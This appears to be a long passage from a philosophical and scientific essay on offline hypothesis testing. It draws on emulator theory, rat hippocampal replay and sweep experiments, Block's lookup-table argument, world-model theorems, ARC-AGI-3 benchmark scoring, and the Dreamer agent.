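An emulator can run offline without meeting the fifth requirement, so the requirement is easy to overlook. During movement, the emulator's state is also the agent's estimate of where its body is. If the walker has only one such state and imagines taking four steps, the state changes from 0 to 12 feet while she stays where she is. When she stops imagining, she has lost the record of her actual position.

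She could recover it by looking. With a gain of one half, her estimate would fall from 12 feet to 6, then 3, then 1.5, so she would need several observations to get close to the truth. But looking would not help if she had imagined a change to something out of view, such as moving her keys from the kitchen to the car. She might later look for the keys in the car.

An agent could test a supposition without losing track of the real state by storing that state first and restoring it afterwards, or by using a separate model for suppositions. *Representation 1* cites Grush's example of trying out chess moves on a second board. The player can move pieces on it without disturbing the game. If she tried out moves on the board she was playing on, she would have to remember how to put every piece back.

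The psychologist Alan Leslie made this separation central to his 1987 account of pretend play. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone must not come to believe that bananas are telephones. Leslie also used the word "decoupling", but he meant separating the pretence from the child's ordinary beliefs. Most of a person's beliefs are decoupled in Sterelny's sense, because they can guide many different actions, but not in Leslie's, because she takes them to be true.

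The separation cannot be complete, since a supposition is useful only if the agent can combine it with what it knows. The ape that imagines a box under some fruit needs its real knowledge of how high the fruit is and how sturdy the box is. It must also be able to retain what it learns from the supposition, which is that *if* the box were there, it could reach the fruit. The fifth requirement can be understood to mean that only a conditional conclusion of this kind should enter the agent's record.

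### Why running offline is not enough

Suppose that random brain activity drives the walker's emulator while she sleeps, without her senses correcting it or her muscles moving. Suppose also that the same emulator states guide many kinds of behaviour when she is awake, so they are decoupled in Sterelny's sense too. She is still not testing anything if nothing in her assesses the emulator's predictions and they don't affect what she later does or believes.

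An agent could test candidate actions, though slowly, by generating them at random, predicting the result of each one and keeping the best. So the problem isn't that the activity is random. Whether it counts as a test depends on how the agent treats the predictions.

*Computational Thinkers* describes a system designed by Bartlett Mel that comes close to testing a hypothesis offline. A neural network moved around a simulated world of wire-frame shapes and learned to predict its next view from its current view and motor command. It could then block its visual input, turn off its walking, and produce a series of views as though it were walking around an object. This meets the second requirement, and the first if we count each unexecuted command as a candidate. But it counts as a test only if the system uses the views to decide something, such as which way to walk.

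Idle replay is harder to classify. A resting animal's brain may replay a route, and Shea reports that researchers think this helps consolidate the animal's memory of where places are. Such replay could affect what the animal does later, and so appear to meet the fourth requirement. But if it strengthens the memory of a route regardless of whether the route leads to food or danger, the effect does not come from an assessment.

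Other replay may also count as testing a hypothesis offline. Shea also describes simulations that an agent runs when it has no immediate choice to make, and that train the habits it relies on later. Suppose an agent predicts in simulation that turning left leads to less food than turning right, and this makes it less likely to turn left. The agent has then used predicted results to compare two actions and adjust its behaviour. To call this a test, we need evidence that a different prediction would have had a different effect, but we don't need to assume that the agent was aware of the test.

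An agent could also meet all five requirements without using its model for many things. Suppose an animal uses an emulator only for reaching. If it can compare two reaches beforehand and choose the better one, it can test hypotheses about reaching. But by Sterelny's standard the emulator's states might not be decoupled, because they would serve only one kind of behaviour.

### Testing an action and testing the model

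The walker who compares three steps with four is testing an action against her model, and she takes the model's 3-foot stride for granted. However often she repeats the comparison, she will get 9 feet and 12 feet. To test the model itself, she needs information from outside it. If she takes one step and looks, she will find she has moved half a foot less than predicted.

A single discrepancy might be due to a slip or a misjudged distance. But predictions that are too high at every step are a reason to change the model, not just the estimate of the walker's position. In the table, the walker with a gain of one half corrects her estimated position four times, but she still expects the next step to be 3 feet long. Until she also learns a new stride length, her offline predictions will be as bad as before.

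How much an agent can learn offline depends on how good its model is. A player who tries out four legal moves on a second chessboard reaches exactly the position those moves would produce in the real game, although she may be wrong about which moves her opponent will choose. The walker's model is less reliable, because the outcome it predicts for a series of actions may not match what those actions would actually produce.

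According to Shea, an agent can learn from a model it already has because it may not be able to use the model's information in thought until a simulation makes it available. He cites experiments by Schwartz and Black in which people predicted when water would spill from a tipped glass. People who reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, while those who imagined tipping the glass could get it right. Their systems for seeing and moving apparently stored the information in a form they could not recall as a fact.

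An agent can sometimes find a mistake in its model without making a new observation. Suppose the walker remembers that the corridor is 30 feet long and that she once took 12 steps to walk it, but her model predicts 10. She can sit in a chair, compare the prediction with her memory, and discover that something is wrong. If she trusts both memories, she can also work out that her stride is 2.5 feet. But this information came from the world, when she counted her steps and learned the corridor's length. If she doubts one of her memories, she may have to measure the corridor or walk it again.

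Offline testing cannot reveal a change that has left no trace in what an agent knows. Bodies change as limbs grow and muscles weaken, so an emulator needs feedback from real movements to remain accurate. Grush uses this to explain why some people can move a phantom limb at will after an amputation and others cannot. Those who cannot were often paralysed in that limb before the amputation, while those who can usually were not. Grush suggests that during the paralysis, the emulator received feedback showing that commands had no effect, and learned to predict no movement. In his account, the other group's emulators never received this feedback, so they can continue to predict movement long after the limb is gone. The pattern has exceptions, and Grush's source for it is a personal communication from the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran.

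## Can decoupled activity be measured in animal brains?

When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, its behaviour alone may not show whether it is comparing the two paths. Neuroscientists can get more evidence from the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, because its activity sometimes corresponds to a place other than where the rat is.

### Reading a location from place cells

Many neurons in a rat's hippocampus, called place cells, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. Since different cells fire in different places, the pattern of firing across many cells indicates where the rat is. To build a decoder, researchers record the cells while the rat runs around and measure how often each one fires at each location. The decoder then takes a new pattern of firing and calculates which location best explains it.

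Suppose a maze has a stem, a left arm and a right arm, and we record one place cell for each. In a tenth of a second, each cell fires 2 spikes on average when the rat is in the cell's place and 0.2 when the rat is elsewhere. If the spikes are random and independent, and each place is equally likely beforehand, every spike makes that cell's place ten times as likely relative to each of the other two.

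| Spikes from the stem, left and right cells | Stem | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 0, 2, 0 | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the rat is standing in the stem when the second pattern occurs, the decoder gives the left arm a probability of 98%. The rat's brain might be representing the left arm, or the pattern might have occurred by chance. At these firing rates, that exact pattern would occur by chance about once a minute in a rat that stayed in the stem.

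Johnson (2008), in *On the use of cognitive maps*, warns that decoding alone cannot distinguish random firing from a real representation of somewhere else. Experiments record many cells, which helps, and researchers can also check whether the decoded locations form a continuous path. Johnson used a model in which the represented location could jump almost anywhere as a standard for noise, and compared it with models in which the location moved at the rat's own speed, or 15 or 40 times faster.

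### Sweeps at a choice point

In *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, Johnson and Redish (2007) decoded hippocampal activity in rats running mazes with T-shaped junctions. Six rats ran a maze with four junctions in a row, and the correct sequence of turns changed from day to day. Two others ran a maze with one junction, where a low tone meant food was on the left and a high tone meant it was on the right.

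As the rats made a decision, the decoded location swept ahead of them, first down one path and then down the other. It swept ahead more often than behind, so the rats did not seem to be only recalling where they had just been. These sweeps were associated with a behaviour in which a rat pauses and looks back and forth. Psychologists in the 1930s named it "vicarious trial and error", which implied that the rat was thinking about the future (Redish, 2016, *Vicarious trial and error*).

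The sweeps may meet the first two of the five requirements for testing a hypothesis offline. A rat that represents an arm without entering it may be considering a candidate action, and the order of the places in the sweep may be a prediction of what it would pass through. But a sweep doesn't show that the rat assessed either path, or that any assessment affected which way it turned. The representation may also be cued in Gärdenfors's sense, because a rat at the junction can sense where both arms begin.

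Later work found a more regular pattern. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, report that hippocampal activity alternated between two upcoming paths eight times a second. Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, offer a simpler explanation than a rat weighing its options. The entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus, itself alternates between left and right. When they modelled this activity in a T-maze and applied a standard decoder, they got hippocampal sequences that alternated between the arms. In existing recordings from both regions, they also found that the two were tightly coupled and alternated together.

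This does not rule out planning. A built-in alternation could supply candidates for another part of the brain to assess, just as an agent could test actions it generated at random. But evidence of deliberation would then have to come from what the rat does with the candidates, not from the alternation itself.

### Sequences towards a remembered goal

Place cells also fire in rapid sequences when a rat is still. Researchers call this "replay" because many sequences retrace paths the animal has taken. Replay usually occurs during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus.

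In *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) recorded up to 250 neurons at once in each of four rats. The rats searched an arena two metres square with 36 wells. On each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day and moved the next day. The unpredictable well was different on each of the first 19 trials of the day, so each of those trips home began from a new place.

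The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. When a rat was away from home, they were more likely to end at the home well than anywhere else. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, including in the first 19 trials. So the rats were not simply replaying a route they had already run from that well to the goal.

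This is better evidence of prediction than the sweeps at a junction, because the paths crossed open ground and some joined a start and a goal in a new combination. But it is not evidence of assessment, because a rat could decide to go home and then represent the route. The sequence would then match its next movement without having helped it choose.

### Replay that does not predict the next choice

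Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a task to separate a rat's plans from its history of reward. Four trained rats had to find which of eight maze arms gave a large reward and keep returning to it. After 4 to 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to hold its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

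Between 35% and 47% of the ripples contained replay of a part of the maze where the rat was not. While a rat was searching for the new goal, about 20% of this remote replay before a choice was of the previous goal. It would have been 12.5% if all eight arms had been equally likely. Replay of the arm the rat was about to choose was only slightly more common than chance, and not in every rat. It occurred less than once per trial on average.

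Replay also did not predict mistakes. Two rats replayed the upcoming arm about equally often before correct choices and errors, and the other two replayed it more often before errors. A statistical model that used the amount of replay to classify trials as correct or incorrect performed at or very near chance. Rats that had just replayed the previous goal were neither more nor less likely to go there.

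These results are evidence against rats using replay to make the choice that follows. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps to store memories, especially of places that have often provided reward and places the rat has not visited recently. They explain Pfeiffer and Foster's results in the same way. The home well provided reward on every trial, so rats replayed it often, and a bias against replaying recent paths could make the sequences resemble the rat's future path more than its past one.

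This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When a rat in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment was about to go somewhere other than home, the sequences matched the path to that place and represented the home well less. The home well's history of reward can't easily explain this difference, because that history was much the same in both cases. More recently, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reported that sequences in the last three seconds before animals set off differed depending on where they were about to go. Replay may therefore be related to the next movement in some tasks, even if it was not in the eight-arm maze.

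Other evidence suggests that this relation is uncommon in rodents. *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* describes a maze with one safe arm and one where rats received shocks. Most replay occurred at the main reward site between trials. In one rat, two replays at the choice point ran up the shock arm, and the rat then chose the safe arm. We would expect this if the rat had imagined the shock and avoided it, but two events are too few to show that. Another rat had six replays near the choice point, all on trials with no choice to make. *Awake replay* (2025), a review of rodent research, found only marginal evidence that replay contributes to immediate decisions.

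People may use replay both to plan and to preserve memories. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more beneficial. After they learned the result and had no further action to prepare for, they replayed paths they had visited less in the recent past.

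### Could storing a memory be a kind of test?

Replay that doesn't affect a rat's next choice could still be a test, like the simulations Shea describes, if predicting a poor outcome made the rat less likely to take that path later. According to *Awake replay*, new computational ideas and recent data suggest that replay supports this kind of learning from simulated experience.

Gillespie and colleagues doubt that the replay they recorded was adjusting the values that guided the rats' choices, because replay should then have changed about as quickly as the choices did. When the reward moved, the rats soon stopped favouring the old goal, but they continued to replay it often through at least two more complete rounds of searching and collecting rewards. The researchers allow that replay might update values that only partly influence behaviour. To detect that influence, an experiment would need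 to measure later choices as well as the next one.

### Rats that control their place cells

In these experiments, the researchers had to wait for activity about a remote place and then guess what it was for. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (2023), Lai, Tanaka and colleagues instead rewarded rats for producing it. A rat ran on a spherical treadmill to reach goals in a virtual arena while a decoder learned how the rat's hippocampal activity corresponded to its location. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, so that only hippocampal activity could change what happened in the arena.

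In one task, the system moved the rat's virtual position towards whatever location the decoder detected. Three rats took 15.1 seconds on average to reach the goals this way, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, although processing added a few seconds. A fourth rat failed to learn the task. The paths led towards the goals, since the same paths would have taken much longer to reach goals in random places. The rats usually moved their legs as well, but on 10 of 161 trials they reached the goal while keeping still.

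In the other task, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and used its hippocampal activity to move an object to a goal and hold it there. There were 38 periods of at least eight seconds, the longest lasting 44, in which a rat did not move the treadmill. In 34 of them, it was directing the object to the goal or holding it there. Excluding the brief bursts associated with replay made no difference to performance, so the rats were apparently using a slower, more sustained process.

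The rats could therefore represent a remote place for many seconds without going there, which an agent needs to do to consider a candidate. But a tall, visible marker indicated the goal, and the rats usually turned towards it, so the experiment is weaker evidence that they could think of a place unprompted. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rats received no cue to the target location but still learned to activate the representation that earned a reward, and they switched to a different one when the researchers changed the target.

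That is strong evidence that the activity can be independent of the present stimulus. However, the activity usually jumped to the target without tracing a route, so we can learn little from it about prediction. A rat might also learn to produce a pattern of activity for a reward, much as it learns to press a lever, without using the pattern to think about the place. Neither experiment can show that rats ordinarily use such activity to choose, because the researchers' equipment created the link between the activity and its result.

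### Disturbing the activity

To find out whether rats use this activity, researchers need to change it and see whether the rats' choices change. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that planning may depend on theta sequences, brief sequences linked to a slower hippocampal rhythm that is prominent during movement. *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons that help control this rhythm while rats were running. The stimulation disrupted the order in which place cells fired but preserved each cell's relation to its own location. The rats had serious difficulty learning the harder part of a task that required them to alternate between places.

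So the timing of place-cell activity affects learning, though the rats may have failed to store what they needed rather than failed to compare their options. A reviewer of *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay* also noted that theta sequences are difficult to measure once the rhythm has been disrupted. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* provides similar causal evidence for storage, since interrupting ripples during rest and sleep after training interfered with rapid learning in four rats.

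*Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* reports an experiment closer to the moment of choice. Suppressing hippocampal activity while rats were deciding impaired their performance when they had to locate food relative to their surroundings rather than their own bodies. But the suppression could have removed the rats' sense of where they were as well as any comparison between paths. The paper also mentions earlier research that gives reason for caution. Researchers recorded hippocampal sequences towards an important location in animals returning home across an open arena, yet inactivating the hippocampus with a drug had no obvious effect on their behaviour.

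The most specific effect on choice comes from mice. In *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, researchers labelled hippocampal cells that were active in one of two task contexts, then reactivated them while the mouse was in the stem of a virtual T-maze. This biased the mouse's choices in a context-dependent way. In other mice, researchers reactivated cells labelled while the animals sat in the dark, and their choices fell to chance. What the hippocampus represents can therefore influence the next choice. But the cells represented a context, not the predicted result of a turn, and the experiment does not show that the mice assessed anything.

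A more direct experiment would put a different food at the end of each arm, make one food unpleasant, as in the devaluation experiments, and then interrupt only the sweeps towards one arm. If rats use sweeps to assess where each arm leads, interrupting sweeps towards the unpleasant food should make them more likely to choose that arm, and interrupting sweeps towards the good food should make them less likely to choose that one. If sweeps only store memories or reflect a decision the rat has already made, interrupting them should not change the rat's choice on that trial. The equipment would have to work much faster than Lai and colleagues' decoder, which used at least 1.5 seconds of activity, because a sequence may last a tenth of a second.

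Decoding can show that a rat represents a place other than its current location, even if the rat does not use that representation. To show that the rat is testing a path, researchers must also show that its choice depends on what it expects to find there.

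## How much does successful behaviour show?

Researchers can record from a rat's brain while the rat makes a choice, but they have no internal recordings for most agents, including many AI systems. They can see that such an agent succeeds, and have to work out what its success shows.

### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up its replies. Its programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two parties always responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

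Block thinks this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so no capacity to respond sensibly, however broad, is enough for thought. He still accepts that Martians whose minds work very differently from ours could be intelligent, as long as they weren't just looking up stored replies.

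Block's machine also doesn't test hypotheses offline, because it never predicts how the judge would react to a reply. Its table stores replies but not their effects. An agent could still use a table to test its options, by looking up the results of several commands and choosing the command with the best result.

Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. He considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, of which an hour's conversation might contain a hundred, making 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is a good answer to anyone who *defines* thought by behaviour. It matters less if we treat behaviour as evidence about real agents, because we can rule out a table too big to fit in the universe.

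Small tables are easy to build, however, and many tests require nothing larger. An agent that always runs the same maze needs only one stored turn for each junction. Block also gives an example of success that requires no table. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He is sure to score one point in total, from two draws or a win and a loss, without thinking about any of the moves.

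### Four combinations

An agent can also deliberate and fail. The walker who stopped short of the light switch had compared her options, but her model was wrong. In chess, a player can succeed or fail with or without offline testing.

| | Wins | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests moves offline | A player tries several moves on a second board and finds one that forces checkmate | A player tries several moves on a second board but overlooks her opponent's best reply |
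| Does not test moves | Jones beats one grandmaster with moves copied from the other | A player continues a memorised opening after her opponent has departed from it |

Success is still evidence of offline testing if agents that test their options succeed more often than agents that don't. Suppose we think an agent is equally likely to test its options or to act from habit. On a familiar task, both kinds of agent might succeed 90% of the time, so a success would leave the probability that the agent tests its options at 50%. On a task where the old habit is usually wrong, testing might succeed 70% of the time and habit 10%. A success would then raise that probability to 88%.

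Failure on that task would be weaker evidence than success. If agents that test fail 30% of the time and agents with habits fail 90% of the time, one failure would lower the probability that an agent tests from 50% to 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't judge a success without knowing how well the agent would have done from habit.

### The case for relying on behaviour

Daniel Dennett gives behaviour a larger role. He holds that an agent has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour across many situations by assuming that it believes what it ought to in its circumstances and acts sensibly to get what it wants. Dennett calls this strategy the "intentional stance". On his view, we can ascribe a belief without finding a separate item inside the agent that matches it, as people routinely do with one another.

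Dennett's strategy would also work on Block's machine, which seems to count against his view. A defender can reply that no real machine could store enough answers to stay predictable in this way as its situations became more varied. If so, reliable interpretation would be good evidence that the agent had *some* complex internal organisation.

This is a reasonable basis for ascribing beliefs, but offline testing is a process that happens at a particular time. Two chess players may make the same move and both believe it wins, although only one of them tried out the alternatives. Dennett's idea of a Popperian creature depends on this difference.

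### What must a capable agent have learned?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that any agent good enough at varied multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. An observer who knows how the agent would act for each goal can recover those predictions without looking inside it.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probability of an action leading from one state to another does not change over time. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and can observe the whole state.

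A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. If the agent's failure rate is *δ*, its chance of achieving each goal, up to a maximum depth *n*, must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

To recover the agent's predictions, the observer gives it either-or goals. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door 80% of the time. The agent must press the lever ten times and aim for the door to open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The observer sets up the goal so that the agent's actions show which it has chosen. As *r* increases, the better choice changes from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*", and an ideal agent would switch when *r* reached 8. From that switch, the observer could work out that the lever opens the door between about 74% and 84%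 of the time.

More generally, if an action has probability *P* of leading to a particular state, the error in the recovered estimate is no more than

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

For the lever, if the failure rate is 0.1, the maximum error is 0.19 for goals of depth 11, 0.06 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even if the failure rate is 0.9, the maximum error at depth 1,001 is only 0.06. So an agent that often fails must still have learned a lot about its environment if its goals are deep enough. But it may know little about rare events, because the error can be larger than the probability itself.

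Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumption about its failure rate. Even so, the average error in the recovered model fell as the agent learned to achieve longer goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action, an observer can't learn the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses the best action available. To open a door immediately, an agent only has to know that the lever is more likely to work than the chain. It might press the lever whether it worked 99% of the time or 2%. Similarly, a cockroach can reliably escape from toads without any model of what happens after it runs.

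Richens and colleagues do not claim that a capable agent *uses* its model, for example to plan. Their proof treats an agent as a rule that assigns an action to every history and goal, and that rule could be an enormous table. A booklet listing the fastest route between every two stations on a railway would be a similar table. A careful reader could work out which lines are slow from enough of these routes. A traveller who just followed the booklet would always take the fastest route without comparing it with any other. Similarly, an agent's choices may contain enough information for an observer to build a model that the agent never runs.

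An agent can also have an accurate model but plan too badly to meet the theorem's standard of competence, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. The proof assumes that the agent observes the whole state, so it does not show that a capable agent can keep track of things it can't sense.

### Good predictions without the mechanism

For Richens and colleagues, a model is whatever lets an agent predict the next state accurately. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that makes accurate predictions has also learned what produces the outcomes it predicts. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

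They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them, so a network that had learned the law should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described the predicted forces, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula ignored distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law each time.

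The network failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and before training the network treated neighbouring bins as unrelated. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. When they gave a network only the last two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost exactly. A network given 100 positions encoded the force less precisely and the shape of the orbit more precisely. It also made better predictions, because the shape of a whole orbit is less sensitive to noise.

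An astronomer could use the network that encodes the orbit's shape to predict where a planet will be next year. But suppose she wanted to know what would happen if a rocket pushed the planet off course. An ellipse fitted to its earlier positions would give the wrong answer, whereas a model based on forces could account for the push. A model may therefore be good enough to test some hypotheses but not others, and accurate predictions of ordinary orbits won't show which ones it can test.

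### What does a score on ARC-AGI-3 show?

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a set of puzzle games of the same name for testing AI agents in environments they have not seen before. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press keys, click on a cell or undo a move, depending on the game, and nothing changes until it acts. It receives no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules, identify the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned earlier. The designers also checked that a million random actions would not complete any level after the introductory one.

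*Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the organisers use for evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. *VISTA* (2026) gives the scoring formula. The score for a completed level is

the smaller of 1.15 and (*h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the upper-median number for people who completed the level on their first attempt at the game. If *h* is 20, an agent that takes 40 actions gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes 2,000 gets 0.01%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels have more weight, so an agent that completes only the first three levels of a six-level game can score at most 29%.

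Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions, so an agent could try a thousand moves in a simulation without affecting its score, whereas every experiment in the game adds to *a*. Agents therefore have a good reason to test hypotheses offline, but the score depends only on which levels they complete and how many actions they take.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), it also controls the model's context and memory, provides tools and organises planning, and the benchmark leaves these choices open.

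With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, of Astra's scores, only the 62.7% is comparable with the 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because both come from the Standard harness.

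Neither of Astra's scores shows where it tested its hypotheses, if it tested any. It may have tested them in its own reasoning. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes described the rules of a game in compact symbols and listed several moves in order, so Astra represented some moves before making them. But an agent can write down a plan without comparing it with another plan, and ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved.

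The testing may also take place in software around the model. With a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, model the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what it observed. If it used these programs to choose between routes, the model and its programs together tested hypotheses offline, although much of the work took place outside the neural network. ARC Prize treats results with PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

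Finally, an agent can test hypotheses by acting. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a preview version of the benchmark that ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used action counts only to break ties. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in one game, so systematic trial and error could do well, though it would score almost nothing under the current formula. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which rules out exhaustive search in the game but not a few well-chosen experiments.

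Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much a simulation helps. Some agents had to maintain a runnable model of each game, while others only had to describe the game in text. With GPT-5.5, the text-based agent did better than the agent with the simplest runnable-model requirement. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort setting, the text-based agent completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. An agent that also had to check its runnable model against past observations scored slightly higher.

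An agent can therefore do extremely well without maintaining a simulation in code. We can't conclude from the comparison that the text-based agent did well without offline testing, because it could still write short programs and reason about possible moves. The public games were also older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may have been trained on them, and Rodionov makes no claim about how it would perform on unseen games.

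Low scores are ambiguous too. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning on this benchmark. If so, an agent might test its moves carefully and still fail because it had misread the grid. Success on one level may also show little about how an agent will do on the next. Rodionov cites an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which some agents completed an early level without learning a rule they could use later.

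### Tests that would tell us more

An experimenter can make a test more informative by letting an agent learn a game with one goal, then giving it a different goal and looking at its first attempt, as in the experiment with the bell. A stored route to the old goal would not help. But an agent that only combines stored expectations with its current goal could still pass, so the experimenter should also change a fact partway along a route, as in the example of the swapped drawers.

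Richens and colleagues give another reason to change the environment as well as the goal. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a buzzer at the same moment. An agent can achieve any goal that involves them without knowing whether the lamp sets off the buzzer. But if someone removes the lamp, the agent needs that knowledge to predict whether the switch will still turn on the buzzer.

To prevent an agent from testing its ideas by acting, the experimenter could let it explore several levels freely and then give it a single attempt at a new one, with no undo. If the new level required six correct choices between two options, an agent that guessed would have a 1 in 64 chance of completing it, and about a 1 in 262,000 chance of completing three such levels in a row. Richens and colleagues suggest that danger could have had a similar effect in evolution, because an animal that might die on its first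 attempt at a task can't learn the task by repeating it.

The new level should also be one that the agent can't solve by repeating a move that worked before. Even then, a well-trained network might go directly from what it observes to the right action. The experimenter could check for this by limiting how much the agent can reason before it acts. If the agent relies on offline testing, the limit should reduce its performance more on new levels than on familiar ones.

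Results of this kind can be hard to interpret. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the highest effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. More reasoning may help an agent read the grid or keep better notes, as well as compare moves.

Taking away the code interpreter would show whether the agent needs to run its tests as programs. If it still succeeded on new levels at the first attempt, it might be testing moves in its written reasoning or in the network's internal activity, or it might have learned a rule general enough to make testing unnecessary. Researchers would have to examine the reasoning and the activity directly to tell which.

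## Do trained game-playing and robot agents try out actions internally?

An agent that plays a game well may have tried out its moves during the game or earlier, while learning. Some artificial agents use a model of their environment only in training, to improve habits that they later follow without looking ahead. Others run a model each time they choose an action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach "background planning" and the second "decision-time planning".

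The difference matters when facts change after training. In the swapped-drawers example, an agent that plans when it chooses an action can use what it learned at the open drawers the next time it is thirsty. An agent that uses its model only in training will probably keep pulling the chain until it retrains with the corrected model.

### How Dreamer learns from imagined sequences

Dreamer, a series of agents from Google DeepMind, uses its world model in training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) described the third version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and Nature published it in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 has three neural networks. The world model predicts the outcomes of possible actions, a critic estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor chooses actions.

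While DreamerV3 plays a game, its world model turns each image into a compact code and learns to predict the next code. To train the actor, the program starts from a stored moment of play. The actor picks an action, the world model predicts the next code and the reward, and the two repeat this for up to 16 steps. No new images arrive, so each predicted code takes the place of an observed one. The world model then runs much like Grush's emulator with the gain set to zero.

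The program compares the result with the critic's prediction. Suppose an imagined sequence leads to a reward of 1 after 16 steps and no other reward. DreamerV3 reduces the value of a reward by 0.3% for each step of delay, so this one is worth about 0.95 at the start. The actor becomes more likely to choose those actions in similar situations if the critic predicted 0.6, and less likely if it predicted 0.98.

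DreamerV3 doesn't go through these steps when it acts in the game. Hafner and colleagues write that it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". The world model still runs, but only to summarise what has happened so far, and the actor responds to that summary.

DreamerV3 was the first program to learn to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a specially designed curriculum. According to Scientific American (2025), it still needs about nine days of continuous real play to find at least one diamond, while an expert human needs 20 to 30 minutes.

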